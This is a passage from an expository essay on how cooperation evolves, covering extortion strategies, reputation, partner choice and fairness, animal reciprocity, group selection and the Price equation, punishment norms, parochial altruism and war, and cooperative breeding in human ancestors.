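But extortioners do badly with each other. Neither helps after a round in which both refused, so they soon stop helping altogether. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) showed in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that extortion fails in all but very small populations. In simulations of 100 players who all began as extortioners, generous strategies took over. A generous player keeps helping a partner who helps, retaliates only mildly against one who doesn't, and accepts a lower score than that partner gets. When any strategy based only on the previous round could evolve, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance.

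That result depends on extortioners having to deal with one another. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) considers two separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living inside it, where extortioners meet only members of the other population. It reports that extortion can then emerge in whichever population evolves more slowly. The same might happen between castes or classes whose members deal mostly with the other group.

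People sometimes resist extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, paired volunteers with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored every person they played, but they earned less than the generous partners did, because people held back some of their help. This reduced the volunteers' own earnings, but it reduced the extortioners' earnings more. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* describes another experiment, in which the volunteers knew that they were playing a computer and the game was long. Extortion then earned more than generosity. People may therefore resist extortion partly because they resent an unfair partner, a feeling that is weaker toward a machine. A species that learned from its payoffs but felt no such resentment would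 be easier to exploit.

### Reputation

Tit-for-tat depends on two individuals meeting again. Humans also help people they will never meet again, partly because others may hear of it. In indirect reciprocity, individuals help those known to help others, so a helper receives help from third parties.

A similar calculation shows when this works. Suppose cooperators help everyone except those they know to be defectors, and a player knows a partner's reputation with probability q. Among cooperators, a cooperator gets b − c from each round of mutual help. A defector gets help only from those who don't know its reputation, which is worth (1 − q)b on average. Cooperators do better if b − c > (1 − q)b, or q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, they need to know more than a third of their partners' reputations.

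Learning how others have treated each other is much harder than remembering one's own dealings. A group of 50 contains 1,225 pairs. Each member belongs to 49 of them and can know about the other 1,176 only by watching or by hearing from someone else. Animals without language must rely mostly on what they can see. Language can spread reputations much further, but listeners then need some protection against liars.

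Members must also agree on how to judge what they hear. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) describes the dilemma that arises if refusing to help always damages a reputation. Members who punish a known cheat by refusing to help look like cheats themselves, but helping the cheat keeps cheating profitable. In models with random pairing, cooperation rises and collapses in cycles.

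One solution is to judge an act by whom it helps or refuses to help. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes simulations in which such a rule emerged. Under this rule, helping a good individual or refusing a bad one earns a good reputation, and doing the opposite earns a bad one. This is a simple social norm, but it is demanding to apply. To judge a single refusal, an observer has to know the reputation of the individual who was refused, which depends on earlier judgments. If two observers disagree about that individual, they will also disagree about whoever refused to help, and the error can spread.

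### Competing to be chosen

Roberts found that letting individuals choose whom to help was a simpler way out of the dilemma. In his model, cheats then received little help and cooperation was almost complete. Choosing partners is often easier than disciplining them, since an individual only has to leave a bad partner for a better one.

Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued in 2013 that partner choice explains the human sense of fairness. In their account, ancestral humans hunted, gathered and raised children together, and competed to be picked as partners. Someone who took too large a share of the proceeds would lose partners to people who offered more, while someone who took too little would have plenty of partners but gain less from each. People who divided the proceeds impartially would do best. Because people are good at spotting calculated fairness, the easiest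 way to seem fair would be to care about fairness.

This predicts equal shares only between equal partners. Suppose a good hunter adds 6 kilograms of meat to any hunt and a poor one adds 3. Two good hunters can take 6 each, and two poor ones 3 each. If a good hunter joins a poor one and they split the 9 kilograms equally, each gets 4.5, and the good hunter would do better with another good hunter. If they divide it 6 to 3, neither can do better elsewhere. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* reports models in which shares proportional to contribution evolve because the share each partner will accept depends on what it could get elsewhere.

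The example works only if the hunters can easily leave and find someone else. Guala (2013) objects in *Bargaining power and the evolution of un-fair, non-mutualistic moral norms* that partner choice fits small foraging societies and modern democracies but not the long and very unequal period between them. He thinks that norms follow bargaining power, and that fairness results when power happens to be balanced. His view has difficulty explaining why people often condemn the use of bargaining power, for instance when a shop raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. Baumard has replied that the sense of fairness tracks what partners can command over the long run, when short-lived shortages even out. That reply accounts for the shovels but does little to explain centuries of serfdom, when few peasants could leave.

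Warneken points out in *From partner choice to equity* that people also give the needy more than they have earned, which a market in partners does not obviously reward. Partner choice alone also does not explain why fairness is so developed in humans, since many other animals choose their partners too.

### Reciprocity in other animals

The classic case is the common vampire bat, which can starve after two or three nights without food. Bats that have fed often regurgitate blood for hungry roost-mates. Over two years, Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson withheld food from 20 captive bats, one at a time, and observed sharing on 48 days. The amount of food a bat had received from a partner was 8.5 times as important as relatedness in predicting how much it gave that partner. Of the pairs that shared, 64 per cent were unrelated, close to the 67 per cent expected if the bats had ignored kinship.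 Donors started the feeding more often than recipients did, so begging does not explain the sharing. The bats might still have had lasting friendships in which both partners gave food without keeping track of it.

Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish, are more obviously tempted to cheat, by biting off the clients' protective mucus, which they prefer to parasites. The biologist Alexandra Grutter estimated that one cleaner inspects about 2,300 fish and eats about 1,200 parasites a day. Clients that can reach several cleaners tend to go elsewhere after being bitten, while those with only one nearby chase the cleaner. In aquarium experiments by Redouan Bshary and Grutter, clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen feeding cooperatively, and cleaners behaved better when another client was watching. This is a simple form of reputation that doesn't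 require gossip. Cleaners also hardly ever cheat predators, which could eat them.

The longest record comes from superb starlings in Kenya. They live in groups of relatives and non-relatives, where helpers feed breeding pairs' chicks and guard their nests. In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, Earl, Carter and colleagues (2025) analysed 20 years of observations, covering 40 breeding seasons, 410 nests and 563 helpers. The starlings favoured kin, but more than half of the help given by birds in the group where they were born went to non-kin. Many birds switched between breeding and helping, which gave them chances to return help.

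Birds returned help in 142 of the 528 pairs where the researchers could have seen it happen, after an average gap of 272 days. A bird helped at about 3.4 times the usual rate if it had a reciprocal relationship with one of the parents, or 2.7 times after the researchers allowed for kinship. Immigrants accounted for most of this pattern. Females that stayed in the group where they were born never bred there, so other birds could not return their help.

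Many biologists have nevertheless thought reciprocity rare outside humans. Their main argument is that reciprocity is too demanding for an animal, which would have to recognize individuals, remember what each had done and give something up now for a return much later. They also think simpler explanations usually suffice. A bird that helps a neighbour's chicks survive may benefit from living in a larger group, even if the neighbour never does anything for it. Biologists call this pseudo-reciprocity, because the return is a by-product and not a response to the help.

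Earl and colleagues reply that only one version of reciprocity requires careful accounting. An animal can learn to avoid partners it associates with bad experiences, or come to prefer those that have treated it well. Controlled experiments on a range of species have shown such preferences. When researchers played recordings that made certain dwarf mongooses seem to be keeping watch more often, their groupmates groomed them more later that day. Organisms without brains can do something similar, as the soybean plants do when they cut off unhelpful bacteria. Earl and colleagues also point out that reciprocity is easy to miss. The starlings' preference for kin was clear after three breeding seasons of data, but their reciprocity took at least 27 to detect.

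The reply is more convincing about animals' memory than about whether receiving help causes them to return it. Nobody has yet altered how much help a starling receives to see whether it gives more back, and two birds that liked each other for some other reason would produce much the same record. The reply also succeeds partly by broadening the definition of reciprocity. Strict tit-for-tat may well be rare in nature even if many animals treat partners better when those partners have treated them well.

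### Many stable outcomes

Cooperation that benefits both players can take many forms, since repeated games have a very large number of stable outcomes. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it before anyone published it. Roughly, if the players are likely enough to meet again, almost any arrangement can last as long as it gives each of them more than they could secure if the other turned against them.

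In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose that Ann helps Bob every round, Bob helps Ann every second round, and both stop helping for good if either breaks the pattern. Ann gains 3 every other round and loses 1 every round, so she averages 0.5 per round, while Bob averages 2.5. If Ann refuses to help, she gets nothing in later rounds. She therefore does best to keep helping if the chance of another round is above about 0.77, compared with 1/3 if both helped every round. The unequal arrangement needs a higher chance because Ann gives up less future benefit by quitting. If Bob helped only one round in three, Ann would gain nothing on average and would have no reason to keep helping.

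*Four levers of reciprocity across human societies* concludes that reciprocity makes cooperation possible but is not enough to predict how people will behave. They still have to settle on one of many stable arrangements. Several rules for judging reputations can also be stable. Stern-judging is one of the "leading eight" rules, which *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* describes as stable and almost fully cooperative once everyone adopts the same one. The eight rules disagree about some cases, so two populations using different rules could cooperate equally well and call different individuals good.

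The economist Kenneth Binmore believes that fairness evolved to choose among stable arrangements. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, he argues that competition between groups and cultural transmission remove wasteful arrangements, and fairness norms then pick one of the efficient ones left. In his view, people judge a bargain fair if they would have agreed to it without knowing which party they would turn out to be. Judging bargains this way would push different societies toward similar ones, but only if those societies had already evolved or learned to do so. The folk theorem does not require this, and a population could just as stably choose by seniority or strength. The theorem therefore gives little support to the idea that the same games would produce the same morals everywhere.

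### What another species would need

Reciprocity doesn't depend on a particular system of heredity, so it could evolve in species with very different genetics. It first requires that the same individuals keep meeting. Long lives and settled homes make this likely, while animals that drift in the open sea or breed once and die would have few chances to have their help returned. If b, the benefit to the recipient, is only slightly larger than c, what the helper gives up, two individuals would need to be almost certain of meeting again.

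Cooperators must also be able to direct help at those who return it. Starlings can recognize one another's calls, but recognition may be unnecessary when a partner stays in one place. A client fish can avoid the place where a cleaner bit it, and a soybean plant can cut off a nodule without recognizing the bacteria inside. Reputation requires more, because others have to be able to identify the individual being discussed. If the members of a species all looked, sounded and smelled alike to one another, they could still trade with neighbours that stayed in place, but they could not use gossip to choose partners.

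Differences in power affect fairness more than they affect cooperation. Cleaner fish cheat harmless clients but not predators, and in the extortion models one side can hold the other to a poor share when extortioners seldom have to deal with each other. Among intelligent aliens with one very strong sex, or a caste that controlled all the food, exchange might be common and stable without being what humans would recognize as fair. Roughly equal strength and an easy way to leave would both help to prevent this.

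Finally, there must be something to gain by trading. A meal of blood is worth far more to a starving bat than to one that has just fed, so b can exceed c even though the amount of blood is the same. In *Bargaining and fairness*, Binmore traces human fairness to this kind of food sharing, which he treats as insurance against hunger. Such insurance works only if individuals go hungry at different times. Animals that graze on the same plain and go hungry in the same drought would have little food to offer one another when they needed it, although they might still trade grooming or take turns watching for predators.

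## Competition between groups and the enforcement of norms

Reciprocity becomes harder to sustain as groups grow. Someone who stops helping a cheat hurts only the cheat. But if one villager stops digging a shared canal because a neighbour has shirked, everyone suffers, including those still digging. Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, cite calculations in which such cooperation is unlikely to evolve in groups of more than about ten unless the members are close relatives. Yet people in many societies cooperate with hundreds of non-relatives to dig canals, share meat and fight wars.

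Darwin thought that competition between tribes partly explained how cooperation evolved. He wrote that a tribe whose members were brave, loyal and ready to help one another would defeat most others. But he also saw that the bravest men in any tribe are the most likely to die young and leave no children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. C. Williams and John Maynard Smith convinced most biologists in the 1960s that selection between groups is too weak to overcome this disadvantage.

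### Losing in every group and spreading anyway

Suppose two groups have 100 animals each, and every animal would have one offspring if none were altruists. An altruist gives up its one offspring to do something that gives its group five more, shared equally among all 100 members. Group A has 80 altruists and group B has 20.

| | Altruists at the start | Offspring per altruist | Offspring per non-altruist | Altruists in the next generation |
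|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 4 | 5 | 320 of 420 (76%) |
| Group B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 1 | 2 | 20 of 180 (11%) |
| Both | 100 of 200 (50%) | 3.4 | 2.6 | 340 of 600 (57%) |

Altruists do worse than their neighbours in both groups, so their share of each group falls. Their share of the whole population still rises, because most of them live in group A, which grows much faster.

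The rise is temporary if the groups simply keep growing. The altruists' overall share peaks at about 64 per cent in the third generation and then falls, because by then nearly everyone belongs to group A, where the altruists' share is still shrinking. Altruism can last only if something keeps producing groups with different proportions of altruists.

An equation published by George Price in 1970 separates the two effects:

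WΔp = V₁β₁ + V₂β₂

W is the average number of offspring, here 3, and Δp is the change in the altruists' share of the population. The first term on the right represents selection between groups. V₁ is the variance between groups, the average squared distance of each group's share of altruists from the overall share. Both groups' shares are 0.3 away from the overall share of 0.5, so V₁ is 0.09. β₁ is the effect of a group's share of altruists on its average number of offspring. That average would be 1 in a group with no altruists and 5 in a group of only altruists, so β₁ is 4.

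The second term covers selection within groups. V₂ is the average variance within a group, which is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, in both groups. An altruist has one fewer offspring than a non-altruist in the same group, so β₂ is −1. The first term is therefore 0.36 and the second is −0.16. Dividing their sum, 0.20, by 3 gives 0.067, the rise from 50 to 56.7 per cent.

Altruism therefore spreads when V₁/V₂ is greater than −β₂/β₁. In the example, V₁/V₂ is 0.56 and −β₂/β₁ is 0.25, so altruism spreads. If both groups had started with 50 altruists, V₁ would have been zero and the altruists' share would have fallen to about 42 per cent. In *Did Warfare Among Ancestral Hunter-Gatherers Affect the Evolution of Human Social Behaviors?*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2009) describes a condition of this form as the counterpart of Hamilton's rule in multilevel selection, which is selection that acts within and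 between groups at once.

A calculation based on relatedness gives the same figure. On average, 68 per cent of an altruist's group are altruists, compared with 32 per cent of a non-altruist's group. The difference, 0.36, measures how disproportionately altruists' help goes to other altruists, and it serves as r in Hamilton's rule. With b = 5 and c = 1, rb is 1.8, which is more than c. Multiplying rb − c by the variance in the whole population, 0.25, and dividing by 3 gives 0.067 again.

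*The Price Equation* (2015) derives kin selection and group selection from the same formula and concludes that they are equivalent. Many biologists also regard them as two ways of counting the same offspring. The equivalence concerns the most general version of Hamilton's rule. *Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) distinguishes this version from narrower ones that hold only under extra assumptions. If kin selection and group selection are equivalent, there is little point in asking which one produced altruism, and it is more useful to ask what brought the altruists together.

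Groups often differ genetically because each was founded by a few relatives. Chance also makes small groups differ. Migration reduces these differences. If a quarter of each generation moves to a randomly chosen group, the variance between groups (V₁) shrinks by about 44 per cent every generation unless something restores it. Henrich and Boyd think that human populations exchange too many members for selection between groups to have worked on genes.

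### Cultural group selection

Differences in customs between groups survive migration better than genetic differences do. A child of immigrants has its parents' genes but usually grows up speaking the local language and following many local rules. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson, Joseph Henrich and others developed the theory of cultural group selection, in which groups compete and the norms of the successful ones spread.

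Conformity helps keep groups distinct. If 80 per cent of a village shares meat, a learner who tends to copy the majority has more than an 80 per cent chance of taking up the habit. The village therefore moves toward unanimity, and a few newcomers with other habits make little difference. Punishment has a similar effect, because newcomers who keep their foreign habits suffer for it. Learners can use dialect and dress to tell whom to copy.

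In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared answers to the World Values Survey with genetic data. Cultural differences between neighbouring populations were about ten times as large as genetic ones. This matters because a trait that is costly to individuals can spread more easily when more of the total variance lies between groups. The trait's effect on the group must be more than 99 times the individual's loss if 1 per cent of the variance lies between groups, but only more than nine times if 10 per cent does.

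Norms can spread from successful groups in several ways. Conquerors may kill their neighbours or absorb them, as the Comanche did with captives, whose descendants became Comanche within a generation or two. People may also leave a badly run group for a better one and adopt its rules, or stay where they are and copy a more successful neighbour. Norms spread slowly through conquest. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate that a norm that benefits groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread through most of a region as defeated groups broke up.

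There is good evidence that groups differ in their norms and that some groups replace others, but it is much harder to show that a particular norm spread because it helped groups compete. This claim is most doubtful when norms spread by imitation, because a villager who copies richer neighbours may be making a sensible choice for their own family. That explanation works less well for the many rules, such as a rota for sharing water, that are of little use until most of the village adopts them.

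### Why anyone would punish

Punishment can make people contribute, but some people may contribute and leave the punishing to others. These second-order free riders get the same benefits as the punishers without the trouble and danger of punishing. If people copy whoever does best, they will stop punishing, and then stop contributing.

Henrich and Boyd's solution depends on punishers rarely having to act. Suppose that in a group of 50, contributing costs 10, and a punisher pays 1 to take 3 from anyone who fails to contribute. If everyone punishes, a shirker saves 10 and loses about 150, so almost nobody shirks deliberately. If one intended contribution in a hundred fails by accident, someone lapses about every second round, and each punisher spends only about 0.5 a round. A second-order free rider therefore does only slightly better than a punisher.

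In their model, people copy both the successful and the majority. Without punishment, conformity could keep people contributing only if it counted for more than half in their decisions, and at that level no new custom could spread. With punishment at the costs above, it needs to count for only about 0.3 per cent. If conformity were weaker than that, people could also punish those who failed to punish. They would rarely need to, because one person would have to fail to contribute and another fail to punish them, so even weaker conformity would be enough to sustain this further punishment.

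This explains why punishment lasts once it is common, but not how it starts. A lone punisher among 49 shirkers would lose 49 every round. Henrich and Boyd suppose that chance makes punishment common in some group, which then outcompetes its neighbours. They treat lasting punishment as a by-product of conformity, which they think evolved because it is useful in other ways. Copying the majority is an easy way to learn what to eat or whom to marry, and people cannot easily tell customs that benefit them from customs that benefit the group.

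Other researchers doubt that group competition is needed. In the simulations in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015), punishers benefited personally because the people they punished cooperated afterwards. In *Indirect reciprocity provides a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (2009), Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak found that where reputations matter, groups usually do better when members refuse to help cheats than when they give up some of their own resources to punish them.

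Laboratory evidence fits the cultural account without ruling out the others. In *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, Rebers and Koopmans (2012) found that people punished defectors more when their group was competing with another, but did not punish cooperators more. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) ran successive "generations" of ten students, some of which received written advice from the generation before. The groups got better at coordinating their punishment. People can evidently pass on the practice of punishing, but these experiments were too short to show why humans are inclined to punish at all.

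### Norms that help nobody

In Henrich and Boyd's model, people obey a rule when they expect to lose more from being punished than from obeying. The rule's benefit doesn't affect this choice, because everyone gets the same share of it whether or not they contribute. Suppose a rule required each family to burn a tenth of its harvest. If the neighbours punished any family that refused, burning the grain would be the better choice, and the rule would be as stable as one that required families to help dig a canal. Gintis (2001), in *The Puzzle of Prosociality*, uses a different model and similarly finds that norms can be stable even when they leave both individuals and the group worse off.

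People enforce different standards in different places. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter published results from the same public-goods game in 16 societies. Players could pay to punish others in their group. In some places they punished mainly those who gave little to the shared pool. In others they also punished people who gave a lot, and cooperation stayed low there.

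Two things limit harmful norms. If people can easily leave, they will abandon a group whose rules make life worse. Groups with burdensome and useless rules should also lose to groups without them, but if the New Guinea estimate is typical, this could take centuries. Competition also does little to remove rules that barely affect a group's success. Which foods are forbidden or how people must bury their dead may depend mostly on what some group happened to start punishing.

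### Generosity and hostility together

In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) asked whether war could have favoured genes for altruism. They defined parochialism as hostility toward members of other groups. In peacetime both traits are a disadvantage, because altruists make sacrifices for benefits that the whole group shares and parochial individuals miss the gains from trading with neighbours.

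Their simulation has 20 groups of 26 adults, a quarter of whom move to a random group each generation. Each person is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. An altruist gives up 0.01 to add 0.02 to a pool that the group shares equally, so altruists get back less than a tenth of what they gave up. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant person gains 0.001 from each tolerant member of the other group. Only parochial altruists fight, because tolerant people are not hostile and non-altruists will not risk their lives for others.

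*Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) describes a simulation in which everyone starts out tolerant and non-altruistic, and the other types arise by mutation. Each generation, the groups meet in pairs. The fewer tolerant members they have, the more likely the meeting is to be hostile. If half of each group is tolerant, the chance of hostility is three in four.

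Hostility between two groups is more likely to turn into war when their shares of fighters differ more. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other are fighters. The chance of war is then 20 per cent, the difference between the two shares. If war breaks out, the stronger side has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and otherwise the war is a draw. Each fighter has a 14 per cent chance of dying in either case. If the stronger side wins, half of the losers' survivors die too, and the winners' offspring take their places.

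Over thousands of generations, the simulated populations spent most of their time in one of two conditions. In the first, about 15 per cent of people were altruists, about 15 per cent were parochial, and about a quarter of meetings were hostile. In the second, the shares of altruists and parochial people were each around 85 per cent, three-quarters of meetings were hostile, and 3.6 per cent of the population died in war each generation. Populations rarely switched between the two, but a switch could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

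Parochial altruists did well there because they mostly fought groups that had fewer of them. Even so, each would have left more offspring by being tolerant or selfish. Neither altruism nor hostility could spread alone, since tolerant altruists never fought, and hostile but selfish people lost trade without winning territory.

Choi and Bowles stress that nobody has found such genes, and that teaching can redirect or override human parochialism. The simulation also omits people who trade with peaceful neighbours but fight if attacked, a type that seems important. Its tolerant altruists never fight, even in self-defence. The results therefore show that hostility and generosity can evolve together, but not that a group must hate outsiders to defend itself.

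### How deadly was ancestral warfare?

Bowles later examined whether prehistoric wars killed enough people for this mechanism to work. He counted as war any attack by a coalition from one group on members of another, including ambushes and revenge killings. He found that war caused about 14 per cent of adult deaths on average in both the 15 archaeological studies and the eight studies of recent hunter-gatherers he used.

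He then worked out the largest cost, c*, that an altruistic trait could impose on its carriers and still spread:

c* = 4dλ × (F/(1 − F) + 1/n)

Here d is the share of deaths caused by war, F is the share of genetic variance that lies between groups, n is the number of adults in a group, and λ is how steeply a group's chance of surviving a war rises with its share of altruists. Bowles set λ at 2, so if two groups at war differ by ten percentage points in their share of altruists, the group with the smaller share can expect one and a half times as many deaths.

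For three neighbouring peoples of northern Australia, he used an F of 0.04 and an n of 26. War caused about 21 per cent of deaths among the Murngin, which gives a c* of 0.133, and 4.5 per cent among the more peaceful Anbara, which gives a c* of 0.029. Even the lower cost is substantial, because without competition between groups, a cost of 0.03 would reduce altruists from 90 to 10 per cent of a population in 150 generations.

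But c* is proportional to both d and λ, and Bowles acknowledges that nobody can measure λ for hunter-gatherers. If λ were 1, every value of c* would be half as large. He also converted deaths into an equivalent number of wars in which all the losers died and none of the winners did. If raids killed equal numbers on both sides and no land changed hands, those deaths would not favour the more altruistic group.

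Archaeological estimates of the share of deaths caused by war vary enormously. War accounts for 46 per cent of deaths at one Nubian cemetery but 3 per cent at another nearby, of about the same age. Many mobile foragers did not bury their dead, so cemeteries may represent unusually settled people. Archaeologists may also be more likely to publish signs of violence than its absence, and they cannot always tell a war death from a murder within the group. These problems could make the estimates too high, but others make them too low. Most skeletons are incomplete, and fewer than a third of arrows struck bone, according to US Army surgeons' records from the nineteenth century.

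The evidence is also recent compared with our species, which is around 300,000 years old. None of the burials is more than about 16,000 years old, and the studies of living peoples come mostly from the twentieth century, when contact with farmers and states could have increased violence in some places and suppressed it in others.

In *Myths About the Evolution of War*, Glowacki describes the role of warfare in human evolution as one of the most contentious topics in the field. Those who think war is ancient point to chimpanzees, which kill members of neighbouring groups, while those who think it is recent point to bonobos, which are just as closely related to us and are not known to do so. It is reasonable to think that war was common in some places by the end of the last ice age, but much less certain that it had shaped human genes over the previous 200,000 years. Cultural group selection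 could work with fewer deaths than genetic group selection, because groups differ more in their customs than in their genes and can change customs without anyone dying.

### Boundaries in other species

The Price equation is not specific to humans. In any species whose groups last, differ and compete, selection between groups can favour help that reduces the helper's own fitness, but only if most of the help goes to members of its own group. An altruist that helped all groups equally would lose just as much fitness without giving its own group an advantage. Selection between groups should therefore produce strong cooperation within groups and little sense of obligation to outsiders.

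The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya who number about a million, are a human example. Sarah Mathew and Boyd found in 2011 that their raids on other peoples involved an average of 315 men, most of them not close relatives. The men's own communities punished cowards and deserters. The Turkana admired men who stole cattle from other peoples but condemned raids on other Turkana, even when their own district would have shared the spoils. Fighting with other peoples caused about half of the men's deaths, and violence among Turkana about 1 per cent.

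A million people cannot all be close kin. The Turkana recognize each other by language and custom. Children learn these, so this kind of group boundary can move, as it seems to have done when moral concern widened in recent history. A species that could not learn norms would find it harder to form large groups. In Choi and Bowles's simulations, parochial altruism became rarer as groups grew or exchanged more members. Enforcement alone would not overcome this difficulty, even though honeybee workers police one another's egg-laying without culture.

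Reproductive inequality within groups also affects whether costly helping spreads. *Moral Action as Cheater Suppression in Human Superorganisms* (2017) points out that food sharing, monogamy and shared childcare reduce differences in reproduction among group members. In the two-group example, if food sharing restored half of what altruists lost relative to their neighbours, β₂ would shrink from −1 to −0.5. An intelligent species in which a few dominant animals produced nearly all the young would have stronger competition within groups and need much greater differences between groups for costly helping to spread.

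How such a species treated outsiders would depend on how its groups competed. If groups won by taking territory, hostility to outsiders could help them, although Choi and Bowles's peaceful populations also lasted a long time. Members of those populations traded with outsiders but made few sacrifices for one another. If groups grew mainly by attracting members, they would do better to treat at least some outsiders well, because a reputation for cruelty would deter potential members.

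## The human route to cooperation with strangers

Chimpanzees live among relatives, deal with the same companions for years and fight their neighbours, so kin selection, reciprocity and competition between groups could all have acted on them too. Yet they share far less than people do. When a chimpanzee catches a monkey, the others get meat mainly by harassing him, although he favours his allies somewhat. People bring food home to others who did not help get it, and many treat strangers fairly even when they will never meet again. Researchers trace the difference to how human ancestors raised children, got food or dealt with bullies.

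### Raising children together

A chimpanzee mother holds her newborn constantly. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, people other than the mother hold newborns 85 per cent of the time in the first days after birth, according to *Lonely, stressed-out moms*. The amount of help varies between societies. *Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving* reports that others held children under 30 months old in 24 per cent of observations among the Baka of Cameroon and 15 per cent among the !Xun of Namibia.

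Biologists call a species a cooperative breeder if group members other than the parents help to raise the young. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argues that human ancestors became cooperative breeders and that this changed their psychology as well as their family lives. Hrdy and Burkart (2020) set out the steps in *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*. By about two million years ago, Africa was growing drier and its rainfall was unpredictable. Children grew slowly and needed food from adults for years after weaning. A mother with helpers could wean a baby early and have another while the first still relied on adults. But her commitment to each baby came to depend on how much help she expected.

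Babies therefore had to win over their mothers and other adults. Those best at reading what adults felt and wanted, and at pleasing them, got more care and were more likely to survive. Over many generations, this favoured apes that cared what others thought of them. Hrdy and Burkart call this a thought experiment, but they find some of the same pressures in marmosets, small South American monkeys that also share the care of their young. Young marmosets babble most around weaning, when they most need food from helpers, and adults are more likely to approach a babbling infant.

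Helpers should change too, because shared care works best if they look for chances to help. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested this by placing food on a board outside the enclosure of a whole social group. An animal could pull a handle to bring the food within its companions' reach, but couldn't get any itself, because the food was too far from the handle and the board slid away when the animal let go. The researchers also ran sessions without food, to rule out pulling for fun.

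They tested 24 groups from 15 primate species, including three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich. In a group of lion tamarins, close relatives of marmosets, animals delivered the food in 98.6 per cent of trials in the final session. Lion-tailed macaques never did so in their last two sessions. How much care infants received from anyone but their mother predicted these results better than brain size, tolerance around food, cooperative hunting or strong bonds between adults. The children fitted the same pattern as the other primates.

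This pattern rests on few independent cases. In 11 of the 15 species, including chimpanzees, the researchers tested only one group. All the nonhuman cooperative breeders came from one family of monkeys. Azure-winged magpies, which also breed cooperatively, have shown the same unprompted giving, but *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists cotton-top tamarins and meerkats among the species that failed to help in other experiments. Thornton, McAuliffe and colleagues (2016) add in *Fundamental problems with the cooperative breeding hypothesis* that wild marmosets and tamarins rarely give food to other adults. They mostly give it to begging young, and often resist doing so.

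Shared care may also have allowed human brains to grow. Large brains develop slowly, which leaves mothers with fewer offspring. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, estimate that a primate species without helpers would die out if its brains grew beyond about 665 cubic centimetres. Female gorillas' brains average 434 and women's 1,213, so help must have come before much of the growth. Thornton and colleagues had objected to earlier versions of this idea, arguing that mothers could use the resources freed by helpers in other ways. Marmosets and tamarins, for example, have many offspring and small brains for their size. Helpers may therefore have removed a limit on brain size without creating any reason for brains to grow.

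Shared care explains kindness within a camp better than kindness to strangers, since most helpers in other cooperative breeders are relatives. But Burkart, Allon and colleagues point out that unrelated animals that join such groups often help just as much. Human camps also contain several couples and their in-laws, so a readiness to help could have extended to everyone in the group, though not to people from other camps.

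### Needing a partner to eat

The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasizes food more. In *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012) suggest that as Africa dried, ground-living monkeys competed with human ancestors for plants. These ancestors turned to carcasses left by predators, which they could defend only in groups. Others would have driven off or avoided anyone who tried to keep a carcass to themselves. By about 400,000 years ago, people were hunting large animals together and could no longer manage without partners.

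The paper models this with a game called the stag hunt. Two hunters are each chasing a hare when they see a stag, which they can catch only together. Suppose a hare is worth 2, half a stag is worth 5, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Unlike in the donation game, neither hunter gains by letting down a partner who cooperates, because 5 is more than 2. But the partner may not come. If the partner comes with probability p, going for the stag is better on average when 5p > 2, or p > 0.4. Hunters therefore benefit from being able to make an agreement and keep it.

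Chimpanzees need agreements less. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes noted in a published comment that a chimpanzee that stops eating figs to hunt monkeys can go back to the figs afterwards. If a failed hunt left it with 1.8 instead of nothing, joining would be better whenever p was above about 0.06. Hawkes also doubts that early humans often faced a choice like the one in the game, since Tomasello and colleagues say little about what the alternatives were.

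Anyone who needs partners also has a reason to keep them alive. Tomasello and colleagues write this as sB > C, which is Hamilton's rule with relatedness replaced by s, the helper's stake in the partner. If saving a partner would eventually bring the helper 1.3 more offspring, it would be worth giving up 1.2 to do it. The partner doesn't have to return the favour, only to keep hunting. Tomasello and colleagues call this altruism, but the helper ends up with more offspring, so in Hamilton's terms it is mutual benefit.

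Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, date the second step in their account to about 150,000 years ago. In this step, competition between groups made people see everyone in their own group as a partner. Shared customs then let them cooperate with group members they had never met.

The best-known evidence comes from *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees* (Hamann, Warneken and colleagues, 2011). In one experiment, 24 pairs of three-year-olds pulled ropes to bring four marbles within reach. Three marbles rolled to one child and one to the other. Some pairs had to pull a single rope together, while in others each child pulled a separate rope. The children knew they would play only once, so the child with three marbles had no need to keep the partner willing to cooperate again. That child handed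 over a marble, leaving each with two, in 75 per cent of pairs when they had pulled together and 25 per cent when they had pulled separately.

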